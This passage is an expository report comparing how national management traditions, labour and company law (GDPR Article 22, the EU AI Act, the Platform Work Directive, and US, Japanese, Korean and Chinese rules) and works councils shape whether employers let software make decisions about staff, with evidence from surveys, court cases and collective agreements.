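However, people can use AI without delegating decisions to it. The survey asked people whether they used generative AI for their job, and the most common use was writing messages. A supervisor who drafts an email with a chatbot hands over no authority, and an employee with a good AI assistant may need the boss less. Poland led the Joint Research Centre's list for management by software, yet fewer than 10% of its firms reported using AI in 2025, compared with more than 35% in Denmark. Employer encouragement may explain why Danes use chatbots, but it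 is not evidence of whether managers or software set their shifts.

### Consensus, owners, rules and shareholders

Management scholars also describe national decision-making traditions, which are harder to score. The best known is Japan's tradition of consensus. In the *ringi* system, a junior or middle manager writes a proposal and circulates it among the departments it affects. Each manager adds a seal, and the proposal finally goes to a senior executive. Before it circulates, everyone concerned is consulted privately so that objections surface early. This is called *nemawashi*, a gardening term for digging around a tree's roots before moving it. Decisions take a long time, but firms can carry them out quickly because everybody has already agreed. Many Japanese companies, especially those still run by their founders, don't work this way.

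Where managers approve proposals jointly, software could easily inform or recommend, for example by drafting the proposal. Letting it decide alone would be harder, because no single manager has the authority to hand the decision over. Yet if ten managers each put their seal on a program's proposal, assuming that the other nine have checked it, the program might gain more real authority than it would under one attentive boss.

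Few Japanese firms have management software, which fits the idea that consensus slows delegation. The trust study's finding that Japanese plant managers have little say over hiring also fits. Head offices control hiring because they have traditionally hired for life. But the link to consensus is conjecture. Japanese managers without the software gave the same main reasons for not having it as European managers did, even though European firms don't circulate *ringi* documents. A fairer test would compare Japanese firms that rely heavily on *ringi* with founder-run firms that don't.

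Head offices in India and China keep most decisions, and the trust model suggests that owners there who can't rely on their managers end up with smaller firms. Software that ran a plant's routine operations might let such owners expand. Indians and Chinese are among the people most favourable to AI, but that is not evidence that their employers have begun to use software this way. Conjecture about firms in the Gulf has even less support, because the trust study included no Gulf state.

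Scholars often call German management rule-based because firms write down procedures, define who is responsible for what, and respect technical expertise. A written rule, such as a warning after three late arrivals, is easy to turn into a program, but the rules may also require a particular person to sign the warning. German firms are about as likely as French and Italian ones to have management software, so the tradition has no visible effect on whether they buy it. Codetermination would make any effect hard to isolate.

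The shareholder-led tradition of the United States and Britain has the most support in the AI evidence. Its executives answer mainly to investors, tie pay to results and replace people who fall short. A firm that already ranks its staff has an obvious use for software that does so, and such software is far more common in American firms than in European ones. That difference fits the high American score on rewarding and promoting by performance. It does not show that American managers let the software decide whom to dismiss, and the American practice of rewarding performance may owe much to law. Scur and colleagues report that American factories use more performance incentives in states whose "right-to-work" laws weaken trade unions, although those states share a business culture with the rest of the country.

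## Labour and company law compared

The law limits which decisions an employer can hand to software through rules about software, such as the EU's restrictions on fully automated decisions, and through rules that apply whether a person or a program decides. A German employer, for example, usually needs a valid reason to dismiss a shop assistant, while an employer in Ohio usually needs none. These general rules are older, differ more between countries than the new rules about software, and often restrict employers more.

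The retailer with shops in Ohio, Cologne and Osaka would like to run one program with the same settings everywhere. The program would post the rota on Thursdays and send dismissal letters after 48 hours unless someone vetoed them. Whether the retailer may do this depends on whom it must tell, who can refuse, and whether a person must review the case. The cost of a breach also matters, because breaking some of these rules costs little.

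### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In Cologne, the dismissal setting breaks EU data protection law. If nobody opens the employee's file, the dismissal letter is a fully automated decision with serious effects, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only under one of three exceptions. No German law authorizes such dismissals, and data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. The remaining argument, that the employment contract makes the automation necessary, is weak when a personnel officer could read the files.

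Even where an exception applies, the employee can ask for a person to look at her case, give her side and contest the result. The employer must also tell staff that software makes such decisions and explain its logic. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 on how detailed this explanation must be. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to describe, in terms she could follow, which of her data it had used and how, and that handing over a formula was not enough. The retailer would likewise have to tell a cashier how her late arrivals and speed at the till had led to the flag.

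A breach can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and could permanently close an account if the ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are major. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* explains that a suspension counted as a significant effect because a driver without an account can't work.

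According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews. The fine is about 1,400 times the €584,000 that Uber had to pay in 2023 in the four Amsterdam drivers' case. It was also slow to arrive, as a human rights association filed the original complaint for more than 170 drivers in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL. The money goes to the state, so a driver who lost work in 2019 would still have to sue for compensation.

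The rota is a harder case than the dismissals. One bad Saturday shift hardly compares to a legal effect, but software that gives a part-time cashier 12 hours a week instead of 25 for months roughly halves her income. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a broad view in 2023, holding that Uber's automatic allocation of rides significantly affected drivers. Discrimination law can also apply to a rota. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo in 2020 because its system reduced riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even through illness or a strike.

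The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The Future of Quality Jobs and Workplace AI* describes the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission published in November 2025, as an attempt to simplify the rules on AI and data. One of its proposals would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would give the retailer a much better argument for its dismissal setting, though staff could still ask for a human review afterwards.

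### The AI Act's rules for employers

The AI Act treats certain employment uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that recruit people, inform decisions on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The retailer's dismissal flag is clearly high-risk. The rota program is high-risk only if it assigns shifts based on individual behaviour or traits, for example by reserving the busy shifts for the fastest cashiers. If it forecasts Saturday's customers and fills the shifts with whoever is available, it is probably outside these rules.

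Software that follows fixed rules written by people may not count as AI under the AI Act, a gap Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point to in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. A program that flags everyone who has been late three times would fall outside the Act, even though it may treat a cashier with a sick child more harshly than a subtler model would.

Most of the duties fall on the companies that develop high-risk AI systems. Pape (2026) notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that employers need only inform workers before using such a system and ensure human oversight. The overseers must have the training and authority to override the system, but they don't have to examine each case. Workers can't refuse the system's use, though they can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

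These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Employers have already been banned since February 2025 from using AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the retailer can't use AI to score its cashiers on how cheerful they sound.

### Couriers and drivers

The EU's strictest rule on delegating decisions to software, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, covers only people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them or close their accounts. Platforms must also explain other important decisions and review them on request. They may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, and they must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially. If the retailer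 sold its groceries through a delivery platform, the platform's couriers would have stronger legal protection from dismissal by software than the retailer's cashiers.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the platform work directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will use its implementation to weaken existing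 labour law.

Denmark is among the stragglers even though Danes are the Europeans least willing to accept automatic dismissal. Danish governments leave much of labour law to unions and employers, and the delay may have more to do with arguments about who counts as an employee than with algorithms. The same may be true of Germany. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, called on the government to present a bill before the deadline. The Bundesrat was mainly concerned about delivery firms that hire riders through subcontractors.

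The delay matters to workers because they can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Germany passes a law, a courier in Cologne has to rely on the GDPR, with its exceptions, if a program closes her account, while a courier in Milan can rely on the rule that a person must decide. The EU's court can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

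| Rule | Whom the company must tell | Who can refuse | What a person must do | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The people affected | The people affected, unless an exception applies | Take the decision, or review it on request where an exception applies | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Workers and their representatives, before use | Nobody | Oversee the system | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
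| Platform Work Directive (once in national law) | Workers and their representatives | Nobody, though representatives have a right to consultation | Take decisions to suspend or dismiss, and review others on request | As under the GDPR for breaches of the data rules |

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans a Quality Jobs Act that would bring some of these protections to ordinary employees, but it had not proposed the act by 1 December 2026. The building workers' union federation EFBWW reported that 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters that day, before the act's publication. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped for adoption in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano.

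The EU has not yet settled what its Quality Jobs Act will require of employers. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas, and describes the aim as making automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and reducing excessive monitoring. The law firm DLA Piper's note *The EU Quality Jobs Act* adds that the Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for a law covering transparency, human oversight and consultation of workers. The Commission promised a legislative act in reply but attached conditions that left its content open, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work European Commission keeps its intentions vague*.

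Unions and employers want different things from regulation. Pape writes that the European Trade Union Confederation wants rules based on the principle of human control, while BusinessEurope, the main employers' lobby, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks before introducing it and to suspend it if it does harm. They also want collective bargaining over a system's design, since telling workers about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. Their argument against relying on the GDPR is persuasive, because a rota program can handle personal data correctly and still leave people only four hours' sleep between shifts.

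Even an ambitious proposal would need years to take effect in the shops. The Parliament and national governments would have to negotiate it, and if it is a directive, member states would then have to write it into national law. Twenty-three of them recently missed the deadline for doing so with the directive on platform workers.

### Works councils and unions

In Cologne the retailer must first reach agreement with its works council on the rota program. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over when the working day starts and ends, and over technical devices that monitor staff. Courts apply the second rule to any device capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer bought it for, so a rota program that records late arrivals is covered. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The council can't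 block the program forever, but it can delay it, shape its settings, and ask a court to stop an employer who goes ahead without agreement.

In 2021 the German parliament added three provisions on AI. Employers must tell the council about planned uses of AI in good time. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one. The council's right to approve selection guidelines, the criteria for hiring, transferring and dismissing people, also applies when an AI system draws them up. The retailer's dismissal flag is probably such a guideline if it scores all employees on the same factors, so the council would bargain over the factors and their weights.

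The council has much less power over an individual dismissal. The employer must give it the reasons beforehand and wait up to a week for its answer. The council can object on certain grounds, which usually lets the employee keep working while she sues, but it can't forbid the dismissal. An older rule, unrelated to AI, restricts the software more. German law recognizes a notice of dismissal only on paper with a handwritten signature, so a letter the program emailed after 48 hours would not end the employment.

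German codetermination also has gaps, because it depends on monitoring and working hours rather than on whether decisions are delegated to AI. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employer couldn't monitor the employees' use because they had private accounts, and it had the right to direct how they did their work. By the same logic, a council has no general right to object if head office lets a model choose the site of the next branch. It would get a say mainly if the decision meant closing a shop.

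In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult their elected staff committee before introducing new technology, and must inform it about software for recruitment, personnel management or monitoring. The committee can commission an expert. Its opinion doesn't bind the employer, but the consultation can delay the technology's introduction. In February 2025 a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had started using AI tools before its committee had given an opinion. The company called this a pilot, but the judge found that staff were already working with the tools, suspended the tools until the consultation was over, and awarded the committee damages. Judges in Créteil and Paris made similar orders later that year.

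These orders delayed the tools but did not forbid them, because a French employer can switch the software back on once the committee has given its opinion, even a negative one.

Sweden relies on unions instead of elected councils. Under the Co-determination Act of 1976, an employer with a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before any important change to the business or to working conditions. If local talks fail, the union can take the matter to national level, and the employer normally has to wait for those talks to end before making the final decision. An employer that skips the talks owes the union damages, but the change itself stands. Collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish employees, so the duty to negotiate applies in many small workplaces that would have no works council in Germany.

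On dismissals, countries differ more in their ordinary employment law than in their rules on technology. The table shows what an employer must normally do before dismissing one long-serving employee for poor work or conduct, whether or not a program suggested the dismissal.

| Place | Who must hear of it first | What reason the employer needs | If the employer breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
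| Germany | The works council, if there is one | A socially justified one, in firms with more than ten employees | The dismissal is void |
| France | The employee, at an interview | A real and serious one | Compensation on a fixed scale |
| Sweden | The employee and her union | An objective one | A court can annul the dismissal and award damages |
| Ohio | Nobody | None, as long as the motive is not unlawful | Usually nothing |
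| Japan | The employee, 30 days ahead or with pay instead | An objectively reasonable and socially acceptable one | The dismissal is void |
| South Korea | The employee, in writing | A just one, in firms with at least five employees | Reinstatement and back pay |
| China | The union, if there is one | One of those listed in the statute | Reinstatement or double severance pay |

The French interview comes close to a general right to a human decision, because the employer has to explain the reasons in person and listen to the employee's answer. A manager could still treat the meeting as a formality.

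### The United States

In Ohio the retailer can switch on both settings, because it needs no reason to dismiss people and no federal statute regulates management software as such. Where a union represents the staff, the employer generally has to bargain over changes to working conditions, but unions represent well under a tenth of private-sector workers.

In the United States, federal discrimination law is the main limit on handing employment decisions to software. An employer is responsible if its software screens out older workers or black applicants without a business justification, even if nobody intended it. Software vendors may be responsible too. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers rejected him, sued Workday, which supplied their screening software. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because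 its software took part in the decisions instead of just applying the employers' criteria. This theory doesn't stop employers from delegating decisions to software, even to a program that fires people at random, as long as it is unbiased.

Some states and cities go further. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell staff and applicants when they use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Oregon requires large retailers to post schedules 14 days ahead, whether or not AI writes them, so the Thursday setting would be unlawful in Portland.

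California came closest to adopting a European-style rule. In 2025 its legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and required 30 days' written notice before using such systems for employment decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that it would require notices from businesses using even the most harmless tools, and wanted to see first how well new privacy regulations worked. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a new version in 2026.

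From January 2027, the privacy regulations that Newsom preferred to wait for require larger businesses in California to notify people affected by the use of automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay, the allocation of work and dismissal. Businesses must also explain the logic on request. People can opt out in some cases, though an employer can often avoid this by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a company needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The British regulator applies almost the same test to recruitment software, although a Californian employer can still dismiss people without a reason.

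State rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan has few rules about management software but strict rules about dismissal. Its data protection law has no equivalent of Article 22, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025 carries no penalties for companies. An employer with ten or more staff in a workplace must put working hours in written work rules. When it changes those rules, it must hear the opinion of a union or staff representative but doesn't need their agreement. So the Osaka shop can probably post automatic rotas if they follow the work rules and each employee's contract.

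Japanese courts reviewing a dismissal commonly look at whether the employer warned the employee and gave her a chance to improve. An employer that let software decide and could produce only a score would probably lose. Japanese law doesn't require a human to make the decision, but the employer needs reasons that a manager usually has to supply.

Unions can get information about algorithms through bargaining. IBM's Japanese subsidiary began using the company's Watson AI system in pay reviews in 2019, and a union complained to the Tokyo labour relations commission that the subsidiary would not explain how the system worked. In a 2024 settlement, the subsidiary agreed to disclose which factors the system considered. The case took more than four years and concerned a system that only advised managers.

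South Korea's law resembles Europe's more closely. Since March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights. If consent, a contract or a statute covers the decision, they cannot refuse it but can still ask for an explanation or review. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classes AI used in hiring as high-impact and requires human oversight. Fines under the act are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. A large retailer could absorb that sum far more easily than a European fine of 4% of worldwide turnover.

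China has had rules on algorithms at work for longer than most countries. Its 2021 data protection law lets people refuse decisions that significantly affect them if software alone made them. Regulations in force since March 2022 require companies that assign work by algorithm to improve how their systems allocate orders and calculate pay, working time and penalties. Officials wrote these regulations mainly for delivery platforms, whose riders had been running red lights to meet automated deadlines. It is much less clear how far a cashier could use the right of refusal against her employer.

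Chinese courts have mostly dealt with people who lost their jobs to AI rather than people whom AI selected for dismissal. In Beijing, a company stopped collecting map data by hand and dismissed an employee who had done that work. The company relied on a clause that allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances. The arbitrators rejected this because adopting AI was the company's own choice, and a business can't pass the ordinary risks of its choices on to staff. In Hangzhou, a company wanted to move a quality-assurance worker to another post after AI took over his tasks, cutting his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan. It dismissed him when he refused, and the city's intermediate court ruled in his favour.

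These decisions don't bind other Chinese courts, although officials published them as guidance, and they leave companies free to use AI and to negotiate a fair transfer or severance. Even with these limits, Chinese law protects a worker replaced by AI far better than Ohio law does. Yet surveys show that people in China are among the most favourable to AI, while people in Ohio are more afraid of it. A firm that judged legal risk by national attitudes would wrongly expect more risk in Ohio than in China.

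### Can software sit on a board?

Labour law restricts what managers can delegate, while company law concerns the directors above them. Most of the countries compared here require human beings at the top of a company. Japan and Delaware, where many large American companies register, require every director to be a natural person. Germany requires the same of everyone on a company's management and supervisory boards. A British company needs at least one human director. French law lets a company sit on another company's board if it appoints a person to represent it.

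These rules exist because directors owe duties that courts must be able to enforce against someone. A judge can order a director to pay damages or ban her from running companies, but neither penalty would have much effect on a program. An AI system has no legal personality in any of these countries, so it couldn't sit on a French board even as a corporate member. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested that someone could get around this by setting up a limited liability company whose operating agreement leaves its decisions to software, and then withdrawing as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept such a company for long.

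Directors may still use AI freely for advice, and they may delegate decisions below board level, for example by letting a model set prices, but they remain responsible for supervising what they delegate. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, but the statute was drafted with people in mind, and it is uncertain how far it covers reliance on a program's report. In 2011 an Australian federal judge found that the directors of the shopping-centre group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had trusted management and outside accountants, but the judge held that they should have read the accounts themselves and noticed the error. A board that approves an AI system's summary without reading the documents would be in a similar position.

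A few organizations have nonetheless announced AI board members. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Hong Kong law didn't recognize VITAL as a director, but the human directors had agreed not to invest without considering its analysis. This agreement gave the program real authority, closer to a veto than what many human advisers have, though the directors could cancel it.

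The International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced the AI system Aiden Insight in February 2024. The system attends board meetings as a non-voting observer, analyses company data and comments on risks and strategy. Of the four steps of decision authority, it covers informing and perhaps recommending.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would join its board with a vote. The fund had trained the system on its own documents and past board decisions. The vote's legal standing is doubtful because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons. This may matter little in practice, since one vote can decide a question only when the human directors split evenly, and the government owns the fund and can replace its board.

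An AI system on a board could gain more influence by choosing which options the other directors see than by voting, even as an observer. The works council in Cologne can insist on seeing the criteria before a program ranks the cashiers, while the directors in Astana and Abu Dhabi have to ask for such criteria themselves.

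## Evidence on what worker participation changes

In Cologne the retailer can't switch on its rota program until the works council agrees. Many managers and employers' associations believe, and usually complain, that codetermination keeps decisions away from machines. It could also have the opposite effect, because staff who trust a council to prevent abuses may accept software they would otherwise resist, making it more useful to the employer. Or councils may have little effect on the number of tools a firm uses but change which ones it buys, what data they keep and who makes the final decision.

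Most statistics on councils count the software tools that workplaces use. These counts can show whether councils block software or help bring it in but, like the employer surveys, they can't show who makes the final decisions. The evidence on that comes mainly from case studies.

### Firms with and without representation

Firms with works councils differ from other firms even before they adopt new technology. German employees have to organize the election themselves, and in 2016 only about 9% of eligible workplaces had a council, although most of those with more than 500 employees did. Large firms also buy more software, so a simple comparison makes councils appear to encourage technology adoption. Stettes reports in *Proliferation of works councils and the desire for interest representation* that employees often set up councils in turbulent times or during disputes, and that dissatisfied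 employees want them most. If staff elect a council because they hear that management plans to automate, councils and new technology will appear together even though the council did nothing to encourage it.

*Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) cites an early German study by Genz and colleagues (2019), whose results changed after adjusting for differences between workplaces. In a 2016 survey, managers rated from 1 to 10 how well equipped their workplace was with digital technology compared with others in their industry. Workplaces with a works council had higher raw ratings, but after the researchers controlled for size, industry and the make-up of the workforce, their ratings were slightly lower, at about 5.8 against 6.1. The gap was still 0.3 when the researchers reweighted the workplaces without a council to match those with one on the recorded characteristics.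 Where many employees did physically demanding work, the relationship reversed, perhaps because councils welcome machines that take over heavy lifting.

A gap of 0.3 on a ten-point scale is small, and reweighting can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a dispute over planned layoffs.

In Europe, by contrast, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) found in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use robots and other advanced technologies, in a sample of more than 20,000. *Contested Transparency* examines monitoring, which is closer to management than those technologies are. In 2019, managers at about 27% of more than 21,000 workplaces reported using data analytics to monitor employees' performance. After allowing for country, industry, size and other characteristics, this monitoring was 3.6 percentage points more common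 where employees had a works council, a union or another official body.

In many countries, the right to representation begins at a certain number of employees. Workplaces just above that number should resemble those just below it in almost everything except the right, so comparing them gets closer to cause and effect. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, representation was 4.6 percentage points more common just above it, and monitoring was also more common.

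These two figures are hard to reconcile. Out of every 1,000 workplaces, 46 more have representation above the threshold than below it, and 46 more monitor their staff with analytics. If representation were the only cause, all 46 would have had to adopt monitoring because of it, an effect of 100 percentage points, whereas the ordinary comparison gave 3.6. Part of the difference may come from existing bodies that gain stronger rights above the threshold, which Belloc and colleagues say happens in some countries. Chance probably also plays a part, since the monitoring result is no longer statistically significant in a narrower band around the threshold or among firms with a single site. An effect in this direction is believable, but not one this large. Representation does not generally seem to keep monitoring software out, but it is much less certain that it brings more in.

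In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed workers in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and compared them with similar workers in other plants. They did this separately for plants with and without works councils, so lasting differences between the two kinds of plant do not distort the estimates of how much robots changed workers' prospects in each.

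Councils did not hinder robot adoption. Existing production workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay after the robots arrived in plants with a council than in plants without one. Plants with a council bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. They had always trained a larger share of their staff, and the gap widened from about 5 percentage points to about 15 around the time the robots were installed. The researchers think that a council makes replacing workers more costly, so plants pass up robots that would displace many workers for little gain.

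The method can't rule out that plants with councils would have handled robots more carefully anyway, for example because they had better managers. The effect on staff retention also disappeared where replacement workers were hard to find, since employers there kept their staff without prompting. Still, this is the best statistical evidence that councils change the kind of technology a firm buys rather than the amount. It is weaker evidence about handing decisions to AI, because welding robots don't make decisions about staff.

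### AI in German firms

The newest large survey, *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), covers AI directly. In 2025, interviewers telephoned managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. A similar survey in 2024 covered 385 companies. Every company had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample favoured industries where AI is useful.

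In 2025, 62% of these companies used AI in regular operations, so having a council doesn't keep AI out of a firm. Some used it in decisions about staff, including about 11% that screened job applications with it. The share using AI anywhere in personnel work, including pilots, rose from 18% to 25% in a year. Among the 160 companies that took part both times, it rose only from 16% to 17%, so much of the apparent growth may come from a change in the sample.

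The survey can't show what the same companies would have done without a council, but it does show how often councils have a chance to influence anything. In 2025, 53% of councils said they were involved when the company introduced new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it. By the time a product is finished, someone has usually settled whether it recommends or decides, and most councils had no part in the planning. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two worlds of codetermination, one cooperative and one in which councils have to fight repeatedly for rights the law already gives them. They found both in every industry, and the cooperative one somewhat more often in larger companies.

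Some evidence supports the idea that councils win consent. In *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt*, Krzywdzinski reports that cooperative codetermination was associated with greater employee involvement and acceptance of AI in the 2024 survey. The cause could run in either direction, because a company whose staff trust its management will find it easier to invite the council in. Acceptance is also rising generally. The share of council members who thought employees' acceptance of AI was high rose from 28% to 40% in a year.

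Works councils may also have had less to object to than they expected. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026) draws on a survey of works councils. Many members said that AI had reduced workloads, while they more often associated other digital technologies with extra work. After two years, these companies had slightly more jobs overall. Attitudes could change if future tools rank employees instead of drafting their reports.

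No published study has yet compared how much otherwise similar firms with and without works councils let AI decide. The Oxford Internet Institute plans to study what kind of AI German firms adopt and how they use it by combining the firms' administrative records with new employer surveys. This project, *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, runs until September 2028.

### An experiment in three factories

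Campaigners for stronger bargaining rights often cite *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), which the OECD published in July 2025. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system. Milanez altered the simulation in ways that affected productivity, which matters most to the firm, and job quality, which matters most to the workers. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that, in the participants' judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

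The experiment's main results are the agreement that participants reached and their opinion of it. These are useful because many employers assume that any concession to staff will reduce output. But the experiment did not measure output or stress after months of real use, and people who have just negotiated a compromise have reasons to think well of it. Aloisi and De Stefano omit this qualification when they cite the experiment in their case for bargaining, writing that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. Milanez is more careful and calls for research with more participants, industries and countries to substantiate the findings.

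The experiment is more consistent with councils reshaping tools than with councils blocking them. It is a weak test of blocking, though, because nobody's job depends on a simulation. A council willing to adjust a simulated work schedule might still refuse software that picks people for dismissal.

### What negotiators have won

Written agreements are the most direct evidence of who has the final say. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) collects examples for the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, including Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany and the Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas. The table gives the main terms of some such agreements.

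| Employer | What it accepted | What the terms govern |
|---|---|---|
| A German telecommunications company | To ask for the council's view before any purchase of new technology, to disclose its digital plans two years ahead, and to use AI for better working conditions without sacrificing privacy | Timing and data |
| IBM in Germany | AI systems may make recommendations, but people take the final decision | The last word |
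| Just Eat in Spain | People supervise the algorithm that manages couriers, and a joint committee with the unions can ask how it works | The last word and information |
| UPS in the United States | No dismissal based only on GPS data, except for dishonesty | The last word on dismissal |
| Las Vegas hotels and casinos | Advance notice of technology that affects jobs, severance pay for people it replaces, and bargaining over tools that track staff | Timing, cost and data |

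None of these agreements bans the software. Those at the telecommunications company and in Las Vegas mainly regulate when the employer must give notice and how it may use tracking tools and data, while those at IBM, Just Eat and UPS limit what software may decide without a person. At the telecommunications company, advance notice may matter more than any single rule because it involves the council in planning, a stage most German councils miss.

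The UPS clause gives drivers in Ohio a protection against dismissal by software that Ohio law doesn't give to retail cashiers. A strong union can thus obtain by contract roughly what European legislators are still debating, but very few private-sector workers in America have a strong union. IBM allows a comparison between Japan and Germany within a single employer. In Japan, a union needed more than four years of proceedings to learn which factors IBM's pay software considered. German works councils have a right to negotiate before the company installs anything, which probably explains a large part of the difference, though the two cases differ in other ways.

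Doellgast and colleagues argue that negotiations work best when the employer can't easily escape the result, when workers have support for a collective voice, and when unions act for a wide range of workers. For example, a council that limits the monitoring of call-centre staff achieves little if the company can escape the limits by sending the calls to a subcontractor without a council.

Researchers tend to choose cases where something happened, so this literature overrepresents successful agreements. Special agreements on AI are still rare even in Germany. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey for the Weizenbaum Institute, 31 companies had one in 2025, up from four the year before. The increase is real, since the number also rose from two to 12 among the 160 companies surveyed twice.

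Strong unions have not fully protected Nordic workers from the harms of algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in traditional workplaces* (2024), published by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, brings together case studies from Finnish logistics and retail, Swedish transport, retail and warehousing, and Norwegian finance and journalism. It concludes that the software can support workers but often undermines their autonomy, adds pressure and makes decisions harder to follow. FEPS's 2023 survey of 5,141 Nordic workers found that intensive algorithmic management nearly doubled stress levels compared with workplaces that had none.

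Nordic evidence cited by TUAC suggests that the harm is smaller where workers have substantial influence over company decisions and are seriously involved when the software is introduced. TUAC also notes that 63% of firms in the OECD's employer survey say they consult workers, but that they mainly consult managers. The 63% would include a firm that asked its shop managers about scheduling software but not its cashiers.

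### Too little time and expertise

Works councils often can't make full use of their rights because they don't understand the software well enough. In 2025, only 37% of council members in the Weizenbaum survey agreed that management had given them enough information to understand the AI in use, up from 25% the year before. The share with sufficient training opportunities rose from 42% to 57%, but about half of the councils had still taken no steps to build expertise in AI. The time members had for the subject barely changed.

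Krzywdzinski found in 2024 that in companies with poor labor relations, most works councils lacked sufficient expertise and information about AI, and often time as well. Councils that have to fight for their rights are therefore also the least able to tell whether a ranking tool is fair.

German law lets works councils bring in an expert at the company's expense, but only 17% had used the AI provisions to do so by 2025, and members reported that outside advice had become harder to get. The right to an expert may also have led to more disputes over what counts as AI. The share of council members who reported such disputes rose from 22% to 28%, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect that money is one reason. The employer pays for the expert, and the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one if the software is AI.

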